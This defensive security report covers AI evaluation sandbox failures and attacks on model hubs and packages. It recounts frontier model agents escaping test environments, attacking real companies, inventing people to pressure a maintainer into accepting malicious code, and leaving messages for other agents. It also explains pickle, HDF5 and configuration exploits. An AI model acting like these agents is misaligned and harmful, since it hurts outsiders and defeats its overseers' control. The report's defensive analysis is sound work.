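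Meta has disclosed much less. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson, who told CNN that a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation". Meta also confirmed that the model had exploited a security vulnerability at another company. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann names the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed source for the claim that it changed the victim's internal systems.

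On August 7, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta asking for the missing details: a description of the sandbox and the misconfiguration, a timeline with exact times, and the date Meta had notified the victim (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She gave the company until September 7 to reply.

According to Irregular, different customers' models targeted the same real domain. Models from all three developers may therefore have attacked the same company, although OpenAI and Meta have not identified their victims. An outside evaluator is a shared service, like a package proxy, and a fault in its environment can affect every developer that uses it. Irregular has declined to say whether any other customers were affected.

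### Open access by design at the UK's AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that the institute ran 122 times, with seven models, on simulated company networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which let them download tools as a human attacker would. Between July 25 and July 28, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions outside the exercise, directed at real people and organisations. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions.

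Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in about a fifth of its runs, far more often than Irregular's 1 in 10,000. The two rates are not quite comparable, because AISI counted failed attempts. AISI's agents also knew from the start that they had internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to conclude that the task had no solution within its intended scope.

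In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the change. If the maintainer had accepted it, anyone running the software could have received the malicious code, so this was another attempt to reach outsiders through a shared artifact.

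GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use an outside service to make a server in its evaluation environment reachable from the internet. The attempt failed, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted the server. Still, testers who grant outbound access for downloads should expect that an agent may try to use it to let traffic in.

Agents also left messages and account details on GitHub, and agents in later runs found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Agents with open internet access can use any public website to leave messages for each other, as OpenAI's agents did with Artifactory.

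AISI's sandbox was meant to protect the institute's own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it, but nothing comparable protected outsiders. Willison was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions. AISI says it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A filter that allowed downloads from a few approved sites but blocked uploads and messages would have stopped most of what happened.

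AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by October 1 it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring runs in progress and revised how it designs evaluations, and was ready to resume most of its work.

### Broken, unchecked and absent boundaries

The incidents look alike from the victim's side, but they call for different repairs.

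| | OpenAI's own tests | Irregular's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access the testers intended | Packages only, through a proxy | None | Open |
| Internet access the agents had | Packages only, until they attacked the proxy | Open | Open |
| How agents got out | Unknown flaws in the proxy | Ordinary connections | Ordinary connections |
| Would a connectivity check have revealed the problem? | No | Yes | The testers already knew |
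| Main repair | Remove the proxy's own route to the internet | Block outbound traffic and test the block | Allow only the downloads the task needs |

OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary using previously unknown flaws, which took considerable skill. Anthropic assumed that a boundary existed and never checked, so any program that tried to open a web page could have got out. Irregular's incidents are therefore weak evidence of what the models can do, as the company itself argues, but they show that some testers of very capable models had skipped a basic check.

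### Testing the connection before each run

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside evaluators to verify that configuration before every evaluation.

Checking the network beforehand finds this kind of fault far more efficiently than reading transcripts afterwards. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1% of its 141,006 runs, the chance of including at least one of the six intrusions would have been about 6% (1 − 0.99⁶). But the connection was open whether or not an agent misused it, so one attempt to use it from an affected machine would have revealed the fault before the test began.

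The check has to run from inside the sandbox, because firewall settings show only what somebody meant to block. A small program with the same permissions as the agent tries to reach several outside servers that the testers control. It should try both domain names and IP addresses, over every type of connection the network might carry. If any attempt succeeds, the evaluation does not start. The testers should also run the program on a machine that has internet access. If it fails there too, the program is broken and its failure in the sandbox is not evidence of isolation.

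Every other machine the agent might take over needs the same check. Anthropic says the open access was on "the machines that Claude accessed as part of the evaluation", which could include targets as well as the sandbox. The runs that led to its four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Somebody can change a network setting in that time, so long runs need repeated checks.

The same program can check that the agent can reach its *intended* target. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the agent looked for its target on the internet after failing to reach the simulated one. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable, and AISI is adding a similar check.

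A connectivity check cannot reveal hidden flaws like those in OpenAI's proxy. To find them, Anthropic wants evaluators to first have the model under test try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. This should reveal some weaknesses. But OpenAI's agents had weeks to work and could use one another's notes, so a model's failure to escape in an afternoon is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure.

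Anthropic also recommends telling the agent "You should not access the internet" instead of saying that it has no access. If that statement is false, the agent has a reason to treat whatever it reaches as part of the simulation. But instructions about scope work better on some models than on others. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

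### Who answers for the network

Anthropic's prompt said that there was no internet access, but Irregular operated the environment. With this split, each side can easily assume that the other has checked. A written agreement should name one party responsible for the network, and a sensible division would be the following.

| Duty | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the test needs internet access, and for what | Both, in writing |
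| Configure the network and block everything else | Evaluator |
| Test connectivity before each run | Evaluator, which sends the result to the developer |
| Tell the agent what it may and may not access | Whoever writes the prompt, after seeing the result |
| Provide a model with reduced safeguards | Developer, after seeing the result |
| Stop a run that leaves its scope | Either, without waiting for the other |

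The evaluator is the natural owner of the network because it controls the machines. The developer needs to see the check's results because it is the one removing the model's safeguards, and it can withhold access to the model until it gets them. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, and nobody will do the check by hand every time on that schedule, so it has to be automatic.

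Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to its new practices. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees scope, isolation, credential handling and stopping conditions with outside testers.

Evaluations run in-house still need a named owner. Anthropic searched its own recent evaluations and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a breach outside the sandbox.

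## How have hosted AI platforms exposed one customer to another?

In July 2026, Hugging Face's dataset workers, during normal operation, opened the files that let OpenAI's agents into the company. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz had already demonstrated the risk in 2024, when they gained deep access to three AI platforms, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, by giving each one a model or a job to run. They reported what they found, so these cases show what an attacker could have done to other customers rather than actual attacks.

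### Why platforms open strangers' files

Hugging Face has to open the files users upload because it does more than store and return them. It shows excerpts from datasets, lets visitors try out models on its website, scans uploads for malicious code, and builds and runs applications from users' source code. For each of these services, a program on Hugging Face's servers has to read a stranger's file, and often has to run it. An inference platform, which runs models for customers and returns the answers, has even less choice, because its main service is running customers' files.

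Wiz points out that AI models are in practice code. Many come in pickle, a Python format for saved objects that can also contain code that runs when the file is loaded. Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels those that look dangerous, but at the time of Wiz's research it would still run a labelled model if a user asked.

In its reply to Wiz, Hugging Face said it had considered banning pickle but decided against it for the time being because so many people in the field still used it. It chose to scan files and warn users, which helps them decide what to trust, and to promote a safer format called Safetensors. It also chose to segment the parts of its system where models run, the only one of these measures that protects the platform itself.

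The worker processes that open uploaded files are the most exposed part of such a platform, because they automatically open whatever any account holder uploads. A public web server also takes input from strangers, but its developers decide what counts as a valid request. A dataset worker passes whole files to third-party libraries, some of which were written for scientists exchanging data with trusted colleagues. The worker also usually has network access and credentials that outside visitors lack, because it needs to fetch the file and deliver the result.

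### Hugging Face's cluster and image registry

Wiz's researchers altered a copy of GPT-2, a small public language model, so that loading it would run their own code. They uploaded it to Hugging Face as a private model and ran it through the Inference API, a service that lets visitors try models. Their code ran in a container on a Kubernetes cluster in Amazon's cloud.

From that container, the researchers then obtained the identity of the machine underneath. Cloud companies provide a metadata service, which gives a machine information about itself and temporary credentials for its role, and Hugging Face's containers could query it too. The cluster gave its machines more rights than the programs running on them, so with this identity the researchers could list what was running on the cluster and read secrets. Wiz describes the fault as a common misconfiguration, or insecure default, in Amazon's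 Kubernetes service. A setting that stops the metadata service's responses from reaching containers would have prevented it.

According to Wiz, an attacker could have gone on to reach other customers' private models. Its researchers documented reading secrets and inferred the rest from what such secrets often allow. Stopping there was reasonable, but it leaves unclear how much access these particular secrets would have given.

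Wiz also tested Spaces and found the applications running there fairly well isolated. But Hugging Face first built each application from its owner's instructions in a different environment, which was connected to an internal registry of container images. Many customers shared the registry, which did not limit a build to its owner's images, so the researchers could have downloaded or overwritten any image in it. If an attacker had replaced a customer's image, Hugging Face could have run the attacker's program as that customer's application.

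Wiz recommended authentication even for internal registries. The login's permissions also have to be narrow, because a login that can write to every image would leave the same vulnerability.

Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues. By then it was using Wiz's products, and the two companies presented the work as a partnership, so their accounts are not independent.

In a notice dated May 31, 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to its Spaces service. It said it suspected that the intruder had reached some users' secrets, the keys and tokens that their applications on Spaces use to log in to other services. Hugging Face revoked a number of its own access tokens found among these secrets and recommended that users replace their keys. It also moved Spaces secrets into a key management service and abolished organisation-wide tokens, which had made it harder to trace who was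 using them.

The notice did not explain how the intruder got in, so there is no basis for linking the intrusion to either of Wiz's findings. But when a platform stores keys to its customers' other accounts, a breach of the platform puts those accounts at risk too.

### Replicate's shared queue

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* reports the next case, at the inference platform Replicate. Customers package their models with Replicate's open-source tool Cog, which puts a model and its code into a container. Wiz's researchers uploaded a malicious model, and their code ran when Replicate started the model.

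Replicate ran a trusted process called director alongside each model. Director had far more rights than the model and used secrets to communicate with internal systems that the model should never have been able to reach. According to Replicate's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, an attack was possible only if the model could get raw access to the network connections it shared with director and director's traffic was unencrypted. Both conditions were met, so a hostile model could interfere with director's messages.

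Those messages went to a central queue in a Redis database, where customers' requests waited for a model to answer them. Because all customers shared this queue, separate containers did little to keep them apart. The Hacker News' *Replicate AI Service* (2024) quotes Wiz's conclusion that an attacker could have accessed the prompts and results of all the platform's customers.

Replicate had known that the traffic needed encryption but put the work off because it thought the containers' network isolation gave it more time. It had missed that the model and director shared a network. This is an easy mistake to make with layered defences, because each layer makes the others seem less urgent, and one of them may be missing.

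Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024. Replicate had fully mitigated it within 24 hours, according to Plushcap's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, a summary of Replicate's post. Replicate encrypted all internal traffic and removed some network privileges from the containers that run models. These changes blocked the route to the queue, but customers still shared the same queue.

### SAP AI Core's internal network

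Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how researchers bypassed network restrictions on SAP AI Core, a service on which companies train and run models, without needing a malicious file. They became an ordinary customer and submitted a job, which SAP ran in a container as intended. A proxy beside the job filtered its traffic and kept it off most of the internal network. SAP also checked each job's settings and refused dangerous ones, such as running as root. But it allowed a setting that let the job run under the proxy's user identity, so the job could avoid the traffic rules, which did not apply to the proxy.

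Behind that filter, several internal services accepted requests from anyone who could reach them:

- Six file shares, holding large amounts of customers' code and training data in folders sorted by customer, asked for no password.
- A logging service disclosed the cloud keys to its own storage.
- A server for installing software on the cluster gave out credentials for SAP's container registry and its internal Artifactory server, with permission to read and write.

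The installation server also let the researchers start a program with administrator rights over the whole cluster. With those rights, an attacker could have taken customers' models and datasets, and the keys they had given SAP so that their jobs could fetch data from accounts at Amazon and elsewhere. The researchers confirmed this by retrieving the keys in their own account. An attacker could also have altered files in Artifactory and the registry and waited for SAP's services to load them.

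Wiz reported its findings on January 25, 2024, and SAP fixed the first vulnerability on February 16. Twelve days later, Wiz's researchers got around the patch using two new vulnerabilities. SAP deployed fixes for all the reported vulnerabilities on May 15, almost four months after the first report. OpenAI's repairs to its package proxy in 2026 were similarly incomplete.

Wiz argues that hardening the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. That seems right, because every serious step after the first depended on a service that did not authenticate its callers. Wiz says no customer data was compromised.

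### When the container itself fails

In these three cases, the researchers mostly got around the container by using something they could reach from inside it. The container itself can also fail. Containers on one machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container. Containers that run AI models also need access to the machine's graphics processors (GPUs), and the software that provides this access can have such flaws too.

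*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes a critical flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the company's GPUs. The toolkit connects files on the host machine with locations inside the container. It checked that those locations were safe, but a specially built image could make the check out of date before the toolkit acted on it, giving the container access to the host's file system. Anyone who could choose the image could exploit the flaw, including customers of many AI platforms.

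The two Wiz researchers demonstrated the flaw on two platforms. At Replicate, the host's files contained the password to the central Redis queue. As Wiz had in 2024, the researchers could access customers' prompts and results and interfere with them. At Paperspace, a cloud platform owned by DigitalOcean, they found powerful Kubernetes credentials on the host. These worked on a cluster of more than 700 machines and gave access to customers' secrets, source code and models.

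NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit, and both platforms worked with the researchers on repairs. Replicate had earlier blocked one route to the queue, but the toolkit flaw opened another. If each customer had had a separate queue with its own password, an escape would probably have exposed only the customers whose models were running on the same machine.

A kernel flaw had a similar effect at OpenAI. The company says that on July 19, 2026, agents noticed that their underlying machine had a recently published Linux vulnerability. They adapted an existing exploit, escaped from an Artifactory container, and gained root access on the machine. Because the flaw was already public, updating the machine promptly might have been enough to stop this escape.

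Ben-Sasson and Riancho recommend against relying on containers alone and suggest adding virtual machines, which do not share the host's kernel, or similar protections. OpenAI required small virtual machines for all its research container workloads after the incident. Modal's isolation held that month while an agent had root access in a customer's container, but this is weak evidence that the isolation is strong. The agent may not have tried hard to escape, because the container already gave it the internet access it was seeking.

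### How a hub can process uploads safely

Hub operators should assume that some upload will eventually take over the worker that opens it, and they have to design the hub so that the attacker gains almost nothing.

To produce dataset excerpts this way, a trusted service fetches the uploaded file and passes it to a worker that has no network connection. The worker opens the file and returns an excerpt. Another trusted service checks that the excerpt has the expected size and form, then publishes it. The platform then destroys the worker and starts a new one for the next file. The worker never logs in to anything, so it needs no secrets. It also has no reason to contact the metadata service, internal databases or the software that controls the cluster. The excerpt is still untrusted, so the service that checks it must not interpret it as code.

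Inference is harder to arrange this way because a large model can take too long to load for every request. A platform can instead reserve a worker for one customer and destroy it when that customer has finished. The worker must receive requests and return answers, but it can do so through a connection that carries only that customer's traffic.

Queues, registries and storage need the same separation. A worker should have access only to the files of the customer it is serving. The store has to enforce this limit, because an attacker who compromises a worker can bypass any check the worker runs on itself. The limit also has to cover builds, which were the weak point in Spaces. For cluster privileges, SAP's experience suggests allowing customers' jobs to use only a short list of settings, because SAP blocked the dangerous settings it had thought of but missed the ones that mattered.

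### References inside files

The agents' first successful dataset at Hugging Face was in HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets. An HDF5 file can refer to data stored in another file, and the software will read it from there (Heber, 2026). The agents' dataset used this feature to make a worker return the worker's own files.

The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* disputes that this was a flaw in HDF5. The group, which maintains the format, points out that the feature has existed since 1998 and worked as documented. The library can read only what the program using it can read. The group calls the attack a confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a trusted program into misusing its access. Updating the library would not have removed the worker's access to secrets, so the group is right that the main repair belonged to Hugging Face. But it accepts some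 responsibility for the feature, which scientists designed for trusted files but public services now use on uploads from anyone. It is working on a mode for untrusted files that would deny outside references by default where appropriate.

The group also says the incident involved no memory-safety error in HDF5. That fits the file-reading attack, but OpenAI describes another HDF5 technique, used the same day, that made a worker return a small piece of neighbouring memory. OpenAI does not say whether the fault was in the HDF5 library or in the software around it. Blocking outside references would probably not have been enough, because programs that open complicated files also have ordinary bugs.

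The attack that gave the agents control of a worker also used references. Their dataset included a descriptor, a small file that tells the loader where to find the pieces of a larger dataset. The descriptor could contain templates, text that the loader fills in. The loader evaluated these templates without restriction, so text in an uploaded file could run as a program.

A hub should therefore treat a reference in an uploaded file as code, and refuse to follow it unless a feature requires it. Heber recommends that inspection services identify such references without opening what they point to. The same policy should cover links to other files and plugins that a file specifies for loading.

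Hugging Face first described both of the agents' routes as ways to execute code, but in the later timeline that Schneier quotes, the HDF5 route only let them read files. The correction matters because monitoring for unexpected programs would not have detected a worker reading its own secrets.

### The workers of July 2026 against this design

Hugging Face's dataset workers fell short of the design on every point.

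| Rule | What the workers had in July 2026 | Effect of following the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No secrets | Production tokens and cloud storage credentials | The HDF5 file would have returned nothing that opened another system |
| A new worker for each file | Workers that lasted long enough for a control program to check for commands every five seconds | The agents would have needed a new upload to regain control each time |
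| No route to internal services | Access to the cloud metadata service and a database | Code on a worker could not have obtained the machine's credentials |
| No cluster privileges | Service credentials that the cluster accepted | The agents could not have used them to reach the host or other clusters |
| Access to one customer's data | A credential that could read other users' protected datasets | A stolen credential would have exposed only the uploader's own data |
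| References treated as code | A loader that followed file references and evaluated templates | Both attacks would have failed at the start |

The first and third rules depend on each other. If the workers had held no secrets but kept their network access, the agents could still have run code through the template and collected new credentials from the metadata service. Removing only the network access would not have stopped the HDF5 file from disclosing the workers' secrets in the excerpt. Disposable workers would have helped least on their own, because the agents could evidently repeat the attack, having run code on 41 workers, and stolen keys keep working after the worker is gone.

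Some of Hugging Face's controls worked. Elastic, a security software company, reports that the agents first tried to make the dataset loader fetch data from the metadata service, but a list of permitted addresses stopped them. That list restricted only what the loader would fetch for a dataset, so the agents' own code was able to get credentials from the metadata service once it was running on a worker. A network rule outside the worker would have blocked both requests.

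Permission limits also stopped some attempts. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a machine's temporary credentials, which let it view that machine and its own worker, but the cluster refused its requests for secrets and for wider listings. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys. The agents still got into one secret object that contained 136 keys. Storing so many keys together undid much of the benefit of the refusals, because the agents needed only one successful request.

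The metadata service had also been the weak point in Wiz's research two years earlier. Wiz found the fault in the cluster that ran models, while the 2026 intrusion began on the workers that processed datasets, so Hugging Face may well have fixed it where Wiz found it. A platform that learns of such a fault in one cluster should check every other cluster that opens uploads.

### What Hugging Face repaired

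In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face said it had closed the two routes the agents had first used to get in, removed their access from the affected clusters, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. As a precaution, it began replacing other secrets and recommended that users replace their access tokens. According to Heber, Hugging Face changed how its dataset software handles outside references in HDF5 files.

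Two of the measures go beyond fixing the flaws the agents used. Hugging Face added guardrails to its clusters and tightened admission controls, the checks that decide which programs a cluster will start. Depending on the settings, these could stop an intruder from starting a container with access to its host machine, as the agents had done. The agents had spread through the clusters over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

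Hugging Face's July 16 list does not include removing credentials from the dataset workers, blocking the workers' access to the metadata service or replacing the workers after each file. The company published the list only three days after the intrusion ended, so such changes might still have been in progress. These changes matter more than the repairs to the loader, because the next dangerous file may exploit a different bug. Customers cannot see what a worker can reach, so a hub that has made these changes should publish them and have an outside tester check them by running hostile code on a worker.

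## How can a downloaded model, dataset or package carry an attack?

People who download from a hub open the same kinds of files as the hub's own workers, often on a machine that holds their passwords and keys. A downloaded model can run code on that machine from its weights file or from Python files published with it, and a configuration file can determine which code runs. An attacker can also avoid tampering with the files directly by taking over the name people use to find them or a service that edits them.

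### Pickle

Pickle files can run code because each one is a list of instructions that a small interpreter follows to rebuild a Python object. Most instructions create simple values such as numbers and lists. But some import a function by name from software installed on the computer, and others call that function with values from the file.

A legitimate model file may need to import functions and call them to rebuild the model's more complicated parts. An attacker can use the same mechanism to import a function that runs operating-system commands and pass it a command. The command runs while the file is loading, before anyone has used the model, and with all the rights of the person or service that loaded it.

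*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle models in 929 of them (9.3%). The most popular of these models, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a much higher figure from an earlier survey, which found pickle models in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025. That survey included repositories of any age and judged formats by file extension, whereas Qin and colleagues included only new repositories and checked doubtful files. Those checks ruled out just 580 of 10,125 suspected files, so the gap probably means that newer models mostly use other formats. But older pickle models are still heavily used. In the earlier survey, repositories with only pickle models had more than 400 million downloads a month.

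Datasets can also contain pickled objects. NumPy's array file format, which is common for numerical data, can hold them, but NumPy loads them only if the user allows it.

### Custom code and configuration files

Some models have new components that standard software can't build, so their developers publish Python code for them alongside the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads and runs this code if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found such code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.7% of the total. On two much smaller hubs, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, every repository contained such code.

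The code runs with the same permissions as any other program the user starts. But Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 developer discussions and found that many people thought the setting only let the library load a model's metadata.

Scanners for malicious models mainly inspect saved model files, so they are little help with this code. Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners on the repositories they collected, and none reported anything in the code that runs during loading. General-purpose code analysers found weaknesses in thousands of repositories but no clear malware, so it is unclear how often attackers attack this way. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs in the study known to scan uploads automatically. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed contributions by hand. None of the five hubs fully sandboxed custom code during loading.

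A model's configuration file is usually a short text file of settings, such as the number of layers. One setting can name the Python file that defines the model, so whoever controls that setting chooses which code runs. Other settings can name a place to fetch files from. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes a common setting that attackers can change to send users to a malicious model in another repository. A reviewer who approves the first repository may never look at the second.

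Dataset configurations can be dangerous in the same way. According to Elastic, both malicious datasets that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face in July 2026 exploited a single loader that took its instructions from configuration.

### What Safetensors leaves unprotected

A file in the Safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, contains only arrays of numbers and metadata, such as each array's name and shape. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker would need a bug in the program that reads the file to run code. Independent auditors have reviewed the format, and Kellas and colleagues consider it secure.

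Safetensors protects only the file saved in that format, and a repository may also hold a pickle copy of the same weights. In March 2025, repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. Kellas and colleagues also found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. Software may load the pickle copy instead of the Safetensors file, so a team that wants the benefit of Safetensors should set its software to refuse pickle.

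The safetensors format doesn't protect against malicious custom code or configuration files that come with a model. It also doesn't verify who made the model, a problem that signing and checked promotion address. The weights themselves can be harmful too, because someone can train a model to misbehave when it receives a particular input. Such a model would load safely and pass any check for hidden code.

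### Look-alikes, reused names and a hijacked converter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. By early May, a fake was on Hugging Face under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Hugging Face had since disabled the fake.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake repository that the security company found. The repository's description copied OpenAI's almost word for word but added instructions to download the repository and run a script. The script first faked training a model, then downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials from Windows computers.

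The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. HiddenLayer thinks somebody almost certainly inflated the figures, so there may have been far fewer victims than downloads.

Neither Safetensors nor a scanner for model weights would have helped, because users ran the script themselves. The attack failed on Linux, which most AI servers run, so the most likely victims at an AI developer were staff trying the model on their own Windows computers. A test machine with no saved credentials would have left the attacker little to steal.

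Attackers can sometimes reuse an existing model's name. Programs usually fetch a model by its owner's account name and the model's own name. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and publish a malicious model at the old address. Existing programs would then download it. Models that had moved to another account were also at risk, because Hugging Face's redirect from the old address stopped working once somebody else registered the old account name.

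Unit 42 used this method to run its own code on Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, whose model catalogues still offered models under abandoned names. A program can request one exact version of a model by its commit identifier, a value computed from the repository's contents and history. That request would have failed with an error because the impostor's repository did not contain that version.

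In 2024, HiddenLayer found a different kind of takeover in a Hugging Face service that converted pickle models to Safetensors. The service had to load a pickle file to convert it, so a malicious model could run code there. After each conversion, an automated account proposed the new file to the model's owner. An attacker in control of the service could have stolen that account's credentials and proposed altered files to other repositories. Owners had good reason to accept these proposals, which were supposed to make their models safer. Running each conversion in a separate sandbox, without access to the account's credentials, would have contained the attack.

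### Credential theft through the hub

In November 2026, JFrog's researchers reported a malicious model that sent stolen data to Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises their findings.

On November 24, a new account published what appeared to be a version of Meta's small model Llama 3.2, but instead of weights, its files contained a program that steals credentials. The configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code, and two pickle files carried the same code in case the victim loaded them instead. The chat template, a small program that formats conversations for a model, was a third route. Recent versions of PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building models, block such pickle files by default. The Transformers library runs chat templates in a restricted mode that would have stopped the third route,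 but some model servers run them without this restriction. Neither safeguard applies to custom code once a user has turned on trust_remote_code.

The program collected keys and passwords from the machine's settings, along with any service credentials for a Kubernetes cluster, and uploaded them to the attacker's repository. Companies that download models from Hugging Face have to allow connections to it, so a firewall that checks only the destination would have let the stolen data through. OpenAI's agents had similarly used a Hugging Face dataset in July to pass commands and results. A proxy that allows downloads from the hub but blocks uploads would have stopped the credentials from leaving.

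The program first stole the attacker's own credentials. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it ran on the machine that had created it and published that machine's keys. JFrog concluded from the leaked data that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built and tested the model. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which had code and configuration but no weights. Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The code looked for databases and storage that seemed to belong to one model-serving platform, so the attacker may have had a specific target. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had reached a real victim.

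### LiteLLM and Mercor

A malicious package can spread faster than a malicious model because one package often installs many others automatically. LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets programs use language models from many companies through one interface. VentureBeat reports that in March 2026 a group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, using credentials the group had stolen by compromising Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times.

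The attack spread to Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The attackers took four terabytes of data, including references to Meta's training methods, and Meta suspended the partnership indefinitely. VentureBeat names no source for these amounts. The download figure is also a poor guide to the number of victims, because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly.

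The breach spread from a security tool to the LiteLLM package, and then to Mercor, which used the package. Meta was exposed because Mercor held its information, whether or not Meta had installed LiteLLM. The graph of requests and files described earlier doesn't show this kind of exposure, so a company also needs a record of what information its suppliers hold. Giving suppliers less information, and asking them to delete it when a project ends, limits what a breach like Mercor's can expose.

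A waiting period would have stopped the malicious versions themselves. If a company's package proxy supplies only versions that have been public for at least a day, nobody using the proxy can install a release that is removed after 40 minutes. Security fixes would also arrive a day late, so someone must be able to approve urgent ones sooner.

A second attack in May was even quicker. VentureBeat reports that in six minutes, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, which makes tools for web developers. They had taken over TanStack's release process, so every version carried a valid record of its origin. The attack compromised two OpenAI employees' devices and exposed credentials from the company's internal code repositories. OpenAI was introducing settings that would have prevented the download, but those two devices did not have them yet. The security company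 StepSecurity detected the attack within 20 minutes, so a one-day wait would probably have worked here too.

### How well scanners and safer loaders work

A scanner reads a model file without loading it and looks for functions that could do harm. A restricted loader opens the file but blocks any function that is not on an approved list. PyTorch introduced a restricted loader in 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. Defenders can also load the model on an isolated machine and watch what it does.

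Kellas and colleagues collected 252 legitimate and 84 malicious pickle models to compare such tools. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) later tested more tools, including their own ModelShield, on the same models.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Legitimate models flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 | 16 |
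| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | Scanner | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Scanner | 2 | 91 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One approved list | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | An approved list for each software library | 0 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and watches it | 37 | 0 |

Both restricted loaders blocked every malicious model, but PyTorch's also blocked 95 of the legitimate ones, more than a third. All 95 came from four of the 16 libraries tested: flair, PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO. How much PyTorch's loader would disrupt a team's work therefore depends heavily on which libraries the team uses. Kellas and colleagues found that 15% of 1,426 popular repositories containing only pickle models had at least one model the loader would block.

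Some libraries avoid the problem by turning off the restricted loader. Flair's loading function does this for Flair's own models, so a user can lose the protection without choosing to.

The count of 37 misses overstates how many harmful attacks ModelShield missed. In 23 cases, the supposedly malicious model ran but did nothing harmful, such as printing a message, and one more contained no attack. Others failed because the test machine lacked software they needed or because they targeted Windows. An attacker could still evade ModelShield by writing code that does nothing harmful until a particular input or date. Ali and Case recommend using a scanner as well.

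Malicious models are much rarer on a live hub. Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between March 25 and May 5, 2026. They confirmed that 41 were malicious, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, which is about one in 2,600 of the models from that hub. ModelScan detected 29% of the 41, PickleScan 56% and ModelAudit 93%. These rates leave out any malicious models that ModelShield missed.

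Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was supposed to be a language model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but its main file was only 10 kilobytes. It gave the attacker a command line on any machine that loaded it. People or automated systems downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners caught it. A simple check of the file's size would have raised suspicion.

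False alarms are the larger burden in everyday use. Four scanners together flagged 565 of 10,000 sampled models, but manual inspection confirmed only eight as malicious. ModelShield found five of those eight.

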